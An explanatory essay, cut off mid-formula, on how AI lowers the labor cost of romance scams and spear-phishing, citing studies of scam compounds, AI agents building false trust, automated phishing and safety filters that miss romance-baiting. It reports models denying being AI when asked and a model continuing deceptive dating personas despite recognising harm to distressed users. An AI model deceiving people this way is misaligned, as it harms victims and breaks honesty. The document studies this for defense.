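# Attacker effort as a safeguard, and what changes when AI makes that effort cheap

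## Why most people are never singled out for attack

Attacker labor is the human time someone needs to find, research, contact and persuade or torment one target. Romance scams, spear-phishing, recruitment into extremist movements and organized harassment all require a lot of it because they depend on personal attention. In a romance scam, a fraudster courts a victim for weeks. In spear-phishing, an attacker writes a deceptive message for one particular person, using facts about them. Attackers leave most people alone because each target takes so much time. An effort barrier protects anyone whose targeting would take more work than the attacker's expected gain justifies, though nobody designed this barrier and most of the people it protects don't know it exists.

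Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write, converse and follow instructions, now do some of this work for very little money. How much that matters depends on how much protection people got from the time attacks took. Security researchers were studying that question more than a decade before LLMs could hold a convincing conversation.

Around 2010, some two billion people used the internet, and most of them protected themselves badly. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) cites a survey in which 90 percent of people reused passwords across accounts and 20 percent had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. People are also easy to fool. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) cites an experiment in which generic phishing emails worked on 16 percent of recipients and tailored ones on 72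 percent. Yet the estimates available to Florêncio and Herley put account hijacking at under 5 percent of users a year. If a defense were only as good as its weakest link, as security engineers often assume, nearly everyone would have been robbed repeatedly.

Most people are never singled out partly because there are too few attackers. In the weakest-link view, one defender faces one determined attacker, but two billion people can't each have their own. Even two million criminals would be outnumbered a thousand to one, as Herley points out in the later article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. Attackers therefore have to choose their targets.

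### What an extra target costs

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains the choice by looking at how much more effort an attack takes as it reaches more people. A scalable attack, such as bulk spam, takes barely any more effort for each extra target. A targeted attack needs separate work for each target, so doubling the number of targets doubles the work.

An attacker who spends time on each target reaches far fewer people than one who sends mass email. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. Suppose the spammer just broke even, so that the sending also cost $2,800. Herley calculates that an attacker who spent one hour on each person, at the US minimum wage, could reach 386 people for the same money.

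So the targeted attacker starts out roughly 900,000 to one behind the spammer. She can catch up by succeeding more often or by taking more from each victim, and the two advantages multiply. If the spammer reaches 10,000 times as many people and her victims are worth 1,000 times as much as his, she needs ten times his success rate to draw level. A higher success rate alone won't be enough, because tailoring made the phishing emails only 4.5 times as effective and her deficit is a hundred thousand or more. She also has to identify and target people worth far more than average. Herley estimates that fewer than 2 percent of Americans have above-average wealth, and any time she spends on the rest lowers her average return.

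Each email in that campaign earned $0.000008. If personalizing an email made it 4.5 times as effective, it would add less than three thousandths of a cent, so the personalization would have to cost less than that. In 2010 this ruled out any human involvement. Software can also be too expensive, since a spammer who paid a tenth of a cent per message for an LLM would lose money on the same campaign. Cheap tailoring is profitable where one success is worth hundreds or thousands of dollars.

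Careless people can escape attack when too few others share their weakness for an attacker to profit from looking for it. Florêncio and Herley give the example of a bank customer who uses her dog's name as her password. Suppose 1 percent of customers do this, 1 percent have a dog whose name a script can find online, and 1 percent have a bank username that a script can find. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people tried, and a hundred attackers using the same method would all get into that same account. This estimate depends on what a script could find in 2011. Software that reads people's posts the way a human researcher would can find a larger share of the dogs' names.

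### The attack rule and its arithmetic

Put generally, an attacker who wants money goes after a target when

p × G > C

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is what the attacker gains if it does, and C is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the expected take. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* Herley counts everything in C, including the cost of finding the target and of the cash-out, meaning the work of turning a successful deception into money the attacker can keep, which in some crimes may be a tighter limit than anyone's time.

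Suppose a scammer could take $2,000 from someone who has a 1 percent chance of falling for the story. The expected take is $20. If the attempt requires two hours of human work at $15 an hour, it costs $30 and loses the scammer $10 on average, so he leaves her alone. If an LLM can hold the same conversation for $1, he makes an average profit of $19 from the same person. The amount a target must have for the scammer to break even falls from $3,000 to $100.

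This assumes that the machine is as persuasive as the human attacker, but a much less persuasive machine could also break even. At $1 per attempt, it would need a success rate of only 0.05 percent, one-twentieth of the human's.

When attacks become cheaper, the number of additional people worth attacking depends on how value is spread across the population. Wealth is very unevenly spread, and a common approximation is a power law, in which the share of people worth more than some amount v is proportional to v^(-a). If a is 1.2 and everyone is equally likely to succumb, a tenfold fall in cost multiplies the number of people worth attacking by 10^1.2, or about 16. The fall from $30 to $1 in the example multiplies it by about 59.

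The exponent of 1.2 is only an illustration. Herley's figure of under 2 percent with above-average wealth implies an exponent barely above 1, at which a tenfold cut would multiply the number of people worth attacking by 10 or 11. An exponent of 1.5 would multiply it by 32. The result is best read as growth somewhat more than in proportion to the cut. The size of the population also limits this growth. If one person in a thousand was worth attacking at the start, then at an exponent of 1.2 a tenfold cut raises the share to 1.6 percent and a hundredfold cut raises it to 25 percent. With a cut of a little over 300-fold, everyone is worth attacking.

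A tenfold fall in the price of labor reduces C by less than tenfold, because labor is only part of what an attack costs. The attacker may also pay for stolen data, phone numbers, fake websites and the use of other people's bank accounts. If the labor share, s, is the fraction of the total cost that goes to human time, then when labor falls to a tenth of its price, the new total is (1 − s) + s/10 of the old one.

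| Labor share | Total cost once labor falls to a tenth | People worth attacking, as a multiple of before | The same multiple if labor were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 7.3 | 15.8 |
| 60% | 46% | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 73% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The multiples in this table use the exponent of 1.2. If labor is 30 percent of an attack's cost, even free labor changes little, because the other 70 percent remains. With a labor share of 90 percent, free labor leaves only a tenth of the original cost, which greatly changes the economics of the attack. Two crimes can use the same AI model equally well and still fall in different rows because their labor shares differ.

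### Why some scammers tell implausible stories

The rule p × G > C assumes that the attacker knows the chance of success. A real attacker can't see who will pay and has to put in effort to find out. Herley (2012) models this problem in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* The paper starts from an oddity of the advance-fee scam, which promises a fortune to anyone who first sends money to release it. In an online catalog of such emails, 51 percent named Nigeria as the source of the funds and another 34 percent named some other West African country. By then, the phrase "Nigerian scam" was familiar enough for Google to suggest it as an autocomplete. Scammers who had already made up the rest of the story could surely have claimed to be somewhere less suspicious, such as Switzerland.

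Herley's explanation is that scammers can send emails with almost no effort but must spend hours corresponding with each person who replies. Most of the people who would answer a plausible email would get suspicious before paying, and the scammer would have wasted that time. A ridiculous story puts those people off at the start, and the few who reply anyway are the most likely to pay.

The model works like this. Call a person viable if attacking them would end in a payment, and let d be the viable share of the population. Attacking a viable person nets G, and attacking anyone else loses C. (This G is a little different from the one above, since the cost has already come off.) Going after everybody then pays only if

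d > C / (G + C)

so if 1 percent of people are viable, a success has to net more than 99 times what a failure costs. An attacker who can't meet that condition has to pick, using whatever clues there are, and will make two kinds of mistake: chasing people who never pay, and passing over people who would have. If tp is the share of viable people he attacks and fp the share of non-viable people he attacks, his average profit per head of population is d·tp·G − (1 − d)·fp·C. Attacking more people raises both tp and fp. He should stop at the point where the next batch of prospects would waste more than it brings in.

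Herley considers an attacker looking for viable targets, meaning people who would pay if attacked. Shown one viable and one non-viable person, the attacker can tell which is which 90 percent of the time, and he nets nine times as much from a success as he loses on a failure. If 10 percent of people are viable, his best policy is to attack about a quarter of the population, and he catches 82 percent of the viable ones. If only 1 percent are viable, he should attack just 1.6 percent of the population, and he catches 34 percent of the viable ones and never contacts the rest. A tenfold drop in the share of viable people therefore reduces the number of victims 24-fold.

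If the viable share stays at 1 percent but each attempt becomes ten times cheaper, the attacker again reaches 82 percent of viable people under the same equations. He has to approach about 19 percent of the population to do so, instead of 1.6 percent. The number of victims rises by a factor of 2.4 and the number of people approached by a factor of more than eleven, so most of the additional people approached would never have paid. The factor of 2.4 is much smaller than the 16 from the power law because this model fixes the number of viable people, and a lower cost only lets the attacker be less selective among them. In reality, a lower cost would also make more people worth robbing.

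If an attempt takes no effort, the best policy is to attack everyone. Herley treats this as a special case, roughly that of spam, and sets it aside, but it is close to the normal case for scams in which software answers the replies. Absurd stories should disappear from these scams, because a believable email draws more viable targets and replies from everyone else no longer take up a scammer's time. Scam-baiters, who deliberately waste fraudsters' time, should lose most of their effect, as should Herley's proposed defense of seeding the population with plausible targets who never pay.

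Cheap attempts also greatly reduce a risk that keeps small operators out. An attacker with $10,000 who pays $20 an attempt, and succeeds once in a thousand attempts, has a 60 percent chance of going broke before the first victim. At $1 an attempt, that chance is about 1 in 22,000. Herley describes a trap in which an attacker needs many victims to learn what victims look like, but can't afford to find them until he has learned it. An attacker who can afford ten thousand failures can escape this trap by learning from his own attempts.

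All of this is deduced from a model, and the 2012 paper offers little evidence for it. The paper counts how emails are worded, but it has no scammer's accounts and no comparison of one wording with another. Scammers copy each other, so habit might explain the Nigerian prince about as well. The claim that handling replies takes the most effort is better supported than the claim that scammers word their emails to get fewer replies.

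### The same idea in privacy law and crime prevention

Surden (2007) makes a similar argument about law in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, which is that much of what people think of as their privacy is protected only by the effort it takes to get the information, with no law behind it. Paper court files, for example, are public and can contain Social Security numbers and bank details, but finding them once meant going to the records office, asking a clerk and searching through thousands of pages. Hardly anyone did that on a large scale, so no legislature needed to forbid it. Putting searchable court records online removed that protection, which Surden compares to repealing a privacy law without a vote. Surden calls such protections latent structural constraints, and finds that they tend to fail suddenly because they depend entirely on effort that a new technology can remove.

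Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, put prices on one case. They start from *United States v. Jones*, in which the US Supreme Court considered police who had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Following a car covertly takes five agents in five cars and costs $275 an hour by their estimate, of which $250 is the agents' pay. That is a labor share of 91 percent. A radio beeper of the kind police used in the 1980s cuts the team to two agents in one car, at about $105 an hour. A GPS tracker needs four agent-hours to fit and remove plus a $40 subscription, which makes $240 for the whole 28 days, or 36 cents an hour. The five-car tail would have cost $184,800. (The sums leave out equipment, and also the hours somebody spends going through the data afterward.)

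Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb for courts: if a new technique makes surveillance ten times cheaper, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and the law should restore the balance. They admit that the threshold of ten is somewhat arbitrary. A bigger problem with applying the idea to fraud is that scammers already break the law, whereas police departments mostly obey courts. A new legal rule can replace the lost effort when whoever gained the technique will follow rules. Otherwise, people need another replacement safeguard, one that still protects them when an attack takes almost none of the attacker's time.

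Criminologists have the most practical version of the idea, and some field evidence. Situational crime prevention tries to change the setting of a crime rather than the character of the criminal. The British College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* describes the standard list of 25 techniques, which Cornish and Clarke drew up in 2003. The list has five groups, and the first is "increasing the effort". The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* gives examples such as steering-column locks, anti-robbery screens and tamper-proof packaging. Old proposals to charge senders a small fee for each email apply the same thinking online.

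In 2009, Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures to test the usual objection that crime will simply be displaced, as when a thief who finds one car locked takes the next one. The evaluations allowed 574 checks for knock-on effects. Crime appeared to move elsewhere in 26 percent of the checks, while in 27 percent it fell even in places or for targets that the measure didn't cover. When displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the gain from the measure. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* cautions that the reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" either effect, so the percentages are a rough guide.

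Still, the studies are evidence that a good deal of crime doesn't happen when it takes more effort, which counts against the notion that a determined criminal always finds a way. More crime should then happen when it takes less effort, but that is an inference, since the studies looked at making crime harder. Most of them also concerned physical places, and a scammer who only has to try the next name on a list can switch targets more easily than a burglar who has to cross town.

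### Four questions to ask of each case

Romance scams, spear-phishing, blackmail, extremist recruitment and harassment all take someone's time, but they differ in ways that determine how much would change if AI did the work. Four questions help identify those differences.

1. What was the labor share? At 90 percent, AI can cut the cost of an attack to a fifth or less. At 30 percent it can't cut it by even a third, however good it gets.

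2. Was labor the binding limit? An operation can spend most of its money on staff and still be held back by something else, such as a shortage of bank accounts to receive the proceeds. Cheaper conversation then produces more willing victims than the operation can collect from.

3. How many people sat below the old threshold? If spam or mass calling already reached everybody, there are few new people to expose. If attackers used to pick out executives and the visibly rich, nearly the whole population is new.

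4. Is the attacker after money? Florêncio and Herley leave out revenge, jealousy, curiosity and the desire for fame, and they say so openly. A jealous former partner may put in hundreds of hours at a loss, so no effort barrier of the financial kind ever protected that victim. A recruiter for an extremist group also works without profit, but has only so many evenings in a week and must still decide whom to spend them on. For people like these the hours can be counted, while the gain has no price to set against them.

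## Romance scams: from trafficked workers to AI conversation

Romance-baiting is a romance scam in which the fraudster steers the victim into a fake investment. Criminal syndicates get much of the labor for it from scam compounds, guarded sites in Southeast Asia where many of the workers are prisoners. Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, flew to Bangkok for what he thought was a customer service job. He says in Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) that kidnappers took him from the airport across the border to Myanmar, and that he spent four months in a compound called KK Park.

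*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) describes how compounds use this labor, based on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level scam work, most because traffickers forced them to. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found people mainly through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the sample overrepresents people who got out, and most of them knew the compounds only from low-level work.

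### How a compound divides the work

The work has three stages: first contact, trust-building and extraction. Workers first message strangers in bulk, for example by pretending to have texted a wrong number or by matching with them on a dating app. A Malaysian survivor described having to learn each person's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations, after which the team decided whether to continue. To build trust, the worker then sends daily messages for weeks or months in the character of someone attractive, self-made and good with money. Finally, a senior member of staff takes over, guides the victim onto a fake investment platform and presses for larger and larger deposits. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described such handovers.

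Gressel and colleagues mapped the roles of the roughly 300 people in one division in Myanmar. Of these, 87 percent, or roughly 260 people, made first contact with victims and built their trust. The remaining 40 or so took the victims' money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed the staff.

Workers drop people who have little money, reply rarely, keep raising doubts or never warm to the persona, and they do it early, before the weeks of conversation begin. A wary pensioner with modest savings might well lose them to someone who kept at it for three months, but the worker has better prospects and moves on. The effort barrier therefore mostly protects people who are poor, skeptical or slow to reply. If conversation took no effort, a syndicate would have much less reason to drop them.

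The 87 percent is a share of headcount, not spending, and senior staff presumably cost far more than captives. If one senior person costs as much as five low-level workers, the first two stages account for 57 percent of the division's spending on people. If the ratio is ten to one, they account for 40 percent. The syndicate also has other expenses. Workers register social media profiles with bought identities that cost $70 to $100 each, and one survivor had heard that a copy of a fake investment site cost a little over $200. Compound operators also have to feed and house everyone and stay on good terms with the local authorities.

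However, compounds also earn money from their prisoners. Managers charge them inflated prices for basics, and one family paid $40,000 to get a relative out of Myanmar. This income could make the net cost of a trafficked worker very low and hard for AI to undercut.

### AI inside the compounds

From late 2024 the researchers asked specifically about AI. In the 34 interviews from this period, every insider said ChatGPT was part of the daily work. Workers used it to polish drafts, translate, and suggest replies to messages they pasted in from victims. One worker spoke no English and relied on ChatGPT for all of it. Workers also routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls, which let a whole team share one persona.

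Fewer than 35 percent of these insiders described attempts at automation. Some compounds used an LLM to write varied opening messages, and some were testing whether it could help one worker answer several victims at once. No insider described a compound where AI handled the entire trust-building stage. In routine uses, a person still read the conversation and sent the reply, so AI made workers faster but did not replace them.

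Software companies have since built these uses into products. C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a report by a Washington nonprofit that studies global security, draws on interviews with scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and on an analysis of two sets of software they used. According to the report, one combines four LLM-based translation services and covers more than 100 languages. The other lets a user manage conversations on 15 platforms, send automatic replies written by AI, track targets, and pass them from one scammer to another between stages of the scam.

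C4ADS did this work with the Associated Press (AP), which investigated the compounds together with the television program FRONTLINE. According to The Journal's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation*, ChatGPT had the largest role in the two products, followed by Google's Gemini, and the software also has legitimate uses. The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs found that scammers who bought the software took in tens of millions of dollars. That total is weak evidence of how much AI added, because the same people may have been making money before they bought it.

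*Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), the AP's main story, begins with Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers had brought from southern India to a compound in Myanmar. There he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and had four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people through dozens of profiles, while supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a single month.

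If he worked twelve hours a day for thirty days, he had an average of 26 seconds for each of the 50,000, so nearly all of them can have received little more than an opening message. First contact is already close to a scalable attack. The labor goes into conversations with the people who answer. A hundred conversations in a twelve-hour shift leave about seven minutes for each, which is time an LLM could save.

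His targets also suggest that translation software has widened the range of people scammers can approach. Koorimannil gave his interview in Malayalam, but his targets included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a widowed tailor in Kurdistan, a dairy farmer in Georgia and a student in Indonesia. A compound that needed a fluent speaker of each language would probably have left such people alone, because few of them had enough money to justify finding one. However, these are one man's records of the people he approached, and there are no comparable records from before the software existed.

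OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* traces the same process in a romance-baiting group in Cambodia that used the company's model. The scammers first generated comments to post under a target's social media posts, often ending in a question to encourage a reply. They sometimes wrote about politics but more often about golf, which might have helped them find people with money. Next they generated short conversational messages, apparently for private chats, and soon, often within days, they tried to move the target to a secure messaging app. OpenAI could see little after that. It also couldn't verify the number of victims or how much money they lost in a later scam called Klub Romantis, DatingNews reports.

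### A week of chatting with a person and a machine

None of this establishes that an LLM could build trust alone. Gressel and colleagues tested that in what they believe is the first week-long study of people who unknowingly befriended an LLM. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and gave each one two partners to chat with on WhatsApp for seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, meaning an LLM set up to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

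Both partners followed a seven-day plan that the researchers had drawn from scammers' playbooks and real victims' chats, but kept the conversations platonic. The volunteers had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, by text only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in early 2025, wrote the agent's messages. Additional software gave it a memory of earlier days and the habits of someone texting on a phone. On the fourth day the agent pretended to be ill to gain sympathy. On the seventh day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. This request stood in for a scammer's request to join an investment platform.

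Of the 22 people who finished, 46 percent installed the AI partner's app and 18 percent installed the human's. The volunteers also rated their trust in each partner, and the AI scored higher overall (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time if people trusted both equally). Most of the difference came from emotional trust (p = 0.004) and the sense of connection (p = 0.020). The AI also scored higher on reliability (p = 0.076) and on a scale of trust in online communication (p = 0.085), but those gaps could more easily be due to chance.

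With 22 people, those percentages come to ten installations against four. How strong this evidence is depends on how many of the four also installed the AI's app. If all four did, a standard exact test for paired answers gives p = 0.03. If three did, p is 0.07, and if none did, it is 0.18. The trust scores are therefore stronger evidence than the installations, even though the gap in installations is more striking.

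Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The researchers attribute this to other commitments and lack of interest, and report no sign of harm. Each participant was paired with both the human and the AI, so the dropouts don't bias the comparison as they could with separate groups. But a scammer would also lose people who lost interest. Counting all ten dropouts as refusals lowers the compliance rates to 31 percent for the AI and 13 percent for the human.

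The human partners were a weak comparison for the AI. They came from the first author's university, had six hours of training and did the chatting as part of their regular job. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and the desperation of forced labor, so a syndicate's workers might do better. Volunteers sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI. One called it "a very good listener", and another said that the company was "almost addictive". Some of the AI's advantage may have come from being always available and never busy with anything else. If so, the comparison is a poor measure of the AI's skill, but it still reflects quite well what a scammer would gain by using one, since a worker with a hundred conversations open can't give anyone that kind of attention.

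The two partners also recommended different apps, each with its own story. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app, which some people may have preferred. The AI had also prepared for the request by mentioning two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve the app. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so the volunteers had a university's assurance that these contacts were safe. That probably raised both installation rates, and it means the 46 percent figure cannot be used to forecast how many strangers would hand over money.

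A few volunteers wondered during the week whether their partner was an AI, but nearly all of them dismissed the idea. One asked directly and accepted the excuse they were given. When the researchers later disclosed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, saying that people reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away. Hindsight can make people overconfident, but guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the volunteers must have noticed real differences even though they hadn't been looking for them. A timely warning that a new online friend might be an AI could therefore help, although the experiment didn't test one.

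The study covers only the middle of a scam. The volunteers had agreed to talk every day, so it doesn't measure how many strangers an AI would lose in the first few messages. It also lasted a week, and real scammers can spend months building trust. It supports only the narrower claim that early-2025 models could keep up a false identity for seven days and make educated adults feel close to it, at least as well as briefly trained people could.

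### What the safety filters caught

The researchers then tested whether the filters developers use to catch harmful content would detect such conversations. They couldn't ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had an LLM write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations covering first contact and trust-building. Three experts checked 40 percent of them for realism. The researchers ran all 250 through three filters, along with equally large sets of tax scams, online-shopping scams and ordinary chats. They counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

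| Conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers read the flagged romance-baiting messages and found that every flag was a mistake, so they reported a detection rate of 0 percent. One filter had classed affectionate teasing as harassment. OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the romance-baiting conversations and only one of the ordinary chats, so it responded to some difference between them, possibly little more than length. A conversation with 30 to 50 turns a day for a week has hundreds of chances to set off a false alarm.

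The zero detection rate is less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI and Google designed their filters mainly for abusive language, and both missed the crude scams too. Llama Guard, which has categories for some crimes, caught nearly all the tax scams because those contain threats and urgent demands, which trust-building messages lack. A message asking whether someone has eaten yet is harmless in itself, and a filter that reads messages one at a time can't detect what the sender plans to do in a month. Gressel and colleagues suggest looking at whole conversations for patterns such as fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of investment. But if a human takes over to extract the money, the AI company never sees the talk of investment.

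The team also tested whether a model posing as a person would admit to being an AI. They asked three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, five plain questions such as "Are you a bot?", and repeated each question 20 times. None of the models admitted it in any of the 300 attempts.

### Is AI cheaper than a prisoner?

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in 2024 and 2025 that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying an AI company for every message its model wrote. But *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, December 2026) found that mid-sized open-weight models lower the cost of a romance scam by more than 90 percent compared with human labor in scam centers. Anyone can download and run these models, and their makers cannot monitor or cut off their use.

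The experiment took place in an artificial online world with a dating site, a social network and an email service. Each of 19 models made ten attempts at running a romance scam from start to finish. An attempt counted as complete when the agent emailed its target to ask for a bank transfer and included payment details. Human reviewers checked the system's judgments about which attempts were complete.

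EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) reports that 21 of the 190 attempts were completed, all by open-weight models. Some of the smaller models couldn't manage the full sequence, and the closed models, which their makers keep on their own servers, generally stopped earlier. Each model made ten attempts, so at least three models must have succeeded. A scammer would choose the best of those and could expect a higher success rate than the overall 11 percent.

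The AI cost about 20 cents for a successful run by an open-weight model and about 30 cents for the average run. If that average covers all 190 attempts, the whole set cost around $57, or $2.71 per completed scam, including the cost of failed attempts.

But the targets in this world were programs instructed to go along with whatever the agent proposed. That was a sensible way to test whether an agent could complete every step, but it removes the main expense of a real scam, the time spent on people who never pay. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of AI models running a simulated marketplace scam, explains that such a scheme is profitable only if the AI is very cheap, if most conversations are with people who will pay, or if each payment is large enough to cover the conversations with everyone who doesn't.

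Romance-baiting easily meets the last of those conditions. Gressel and colleagues report that victims frequently lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. At 30 cents an attempt, a scammer who succeeds with one person in a thousand spends $300 on AI for each victim. But a real scam would last much longer than one of these test runs. If it cost a hundred times as much, the scammer would spend $30 per target and $30,000 per victim, and would have to go back to dropping unpromising people early.

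The claim of a 90 percent saving also depends on the scammer's other costs. Total cost can fall by more than 90 percent only if labor made up more than 90 percent of it. That could be true of a scam that ends with an emailed request for a bank transfer, but it seems less likely for a compound with 40 senior staff, a fake trading platform and money to launder. When AI is this cheap, the cost of profiles matters too. A $70 profile adds 7 cents per target if it reaches 1,000 people before the dating site bans it, but $1.40, several times the cost of the AI, if it reaches only 50.

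The insiders' claim also has weaknesses. They gave no figures, and most people in a compound would not know what their bosses would pay for AI. They were also talking about commercial models at 2024 and 2025 prices, whereas Francis, Bright and Gallacher's saving comes from open-weight models at the end of 2026. Gressel and colleagues expected falling prices to remove the obstacle.

The syndicates' new buildings are better evidence than what their workers heard. DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026), a reprint of the AP investigation, describes satellite images that show at least 25 new compounds built deep inside Myanmar since a crackdown along the Thai border in the fall of 2025. Some of these probably replace sites that the syndicates lost. Even so, the syndicates would have little reason to put up so many new buildings for workers if they thought software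 was about to take over the conversations.

Both findings can be true because they apply to different criminals. A syndicate that already holds hundreds of captives saves little by replacing them, and gains more by giving them software that lets each one handle more victims. Someone without a compound, guards or traffickers would have to pay wages, so an AI that costs 30 cents a run would save them a lot. Newcomers who could never have run romance scams at scale before may therefore see the largest fall in cost.

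### A dating network with mostly artificial members

One such business was already operating in April 2026. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a China-based app studio that used Claude models to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. The studio advertised the apps as fully human. Over two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people.

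The personas sent about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly 94 for each person they talked to. A human who wrote one message every 30 seconds for twelve hours would send 1,440 a day. Matching the personas' output would have taken about 117 people working at that rate every day.

The studio earned its money from the conversation itself. Users had a limited allowance of matches and messages and bought more with in-app coins. In a compound, an hour spent with an unpromising target is wasted, but for the studio, a lonely person with $20 to spend was worth talking to for as long as the $20 lasted. The studio didn't steer anyone into a fake investment, so it didn't need senior staff to extract the money. Anthropic's account gives the numbers of people and messages but not the amount of money, so it is unclear how much users lost.

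Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and nothing within a single conversation revealed that the user was paying under false pretenses. In a few cases, including some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model recognized the harm in its reasoning but continued with the persona. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Cheap Date?* that closed models resist romance scams. The results probably differ because less of the crime was visible to Claude. The studio's personas only had to flirt, whereas Francis, Bright and Gallacher had each agent carry out the whole scam, including the request for money.

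About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people whom the studio recruited as gig workers. They did what Claude couldn't, mainly appearing on live video calls and following users back on social media. When they chatted, a smaller AI model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. The studio paid them for each message, call and follow. The AI personas had instructions to deflect requests for video, but a user who had seen one match live on camera had some reason to believe the others were real.

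## Spear-phishing: tailored messages at bulk prices

Unlike a romance scammer, who needs weeks of conversation, a spear-phisher may need only one email. Most of the labor goes into tailoring that email to its reader, a step that bulk phishing skips. Before LLMs, according to *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), a spear-phisher had to study each target and understand the target's language and working environment.

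The work consists of research, writing, sending and follow-up. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) did the first two by hand for four people and timed them. Research took an average of 23 minutes and 27 seconds per person, and writing the email took another 10 minutes and 10 seconds. Sending costs about a cent per email, which pays for web domains. The researchers didn't time follow-up, which covers everything after the target clicks, such as using a stolen password or talking an accounts clerk into paying a false invoice.

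### From writing help to full automation

In 2023, AI could write phishing emails, but people still wrote more effective ones. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier 112-participant study led by the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding, tested emails that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote to look as if they came from Starbucks. According to a summary in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), up to 44 percent of people clicked on the AI's emails, compared with up to 79 percent for emails by human writers who used psychological manipulation. All the emails were fixed templates, so neither the AI nor the human writers researched individual targets.

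The next experiment also automated the research and the sending. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, a preprint of the paper with the timings. They recruited 101 people through universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. For half of them, an AI agent built on GPT-4o searched the web, usually read two to five sources, and compiled a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used the profile to write an email containing a link.

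The researchers judged 88 percent of the profiles accurate and useful. Another 8 percent described the right person but contained little of use, and 4 percent described somebody else. The volunteers had stated where they worked or studied, which made the search easier. An attacker with only a list of names would probably profile the wrong person more often.

Each volunteer was randomly assigned to one of four groups. An ordinary scam email got clicks from 12 percent of its group. An email by human experts and the fully automated AI emails each got clicks from 54 percent, and AI emails that a person could check and correct got 56 percent. Checking and correcting took an average of 2 minutes and 41 seconds per email, compared with 34 minutes to do everything by hand. Full automation cost about four cents per email in AI fees.

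Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 71 percent. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the AI's emails and the experts'.

The experts also did less than a real spear-phisher would. They sent the same email, which offered research jobs in many fields, to all 24 people in their group. The AI's individually tailored emails therefore did about as well as one good email aimed at students in general. An expert who spent 34 minutes on each person might have done better. There was also a formatting mistake in 11 of the 24 emails, where the link covered the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 people clicked, but only five of the other 13 did, or 38 percent. That gap could be chance, but if the oversized link did attract clicks, the experts' email was weaker than the AI's.

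The 12 percent for ordinary scams is probably too high. Heiding and colleagues sent their emails through the normal filters of commercial mail providers, but during pilot tests they dropped the scam texts that filters blocked and toned down the wording until an email got through. The filters blocked none of the AI's emails, so counting the blocked scam emails would widen the AI's lead.

Click rates in all four groups were probably higher than they would be among strangers, because everyone had signed up to receive emails. In the preprint, the researchers argue that the rates may instead be too low, since only 60 of the 101 volunteers showed any activity and some of the others may never have opened their mail. But they counted clicking as activity, so the 60 include everyone who fell for an email, which inflates the click rate among them.

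### Where the "50 times" comes from

Heiding and colleagues then estimated what such emails would be worth to a criminal. In their model, the average profit from one email is

p × q × m − (w × t + k)

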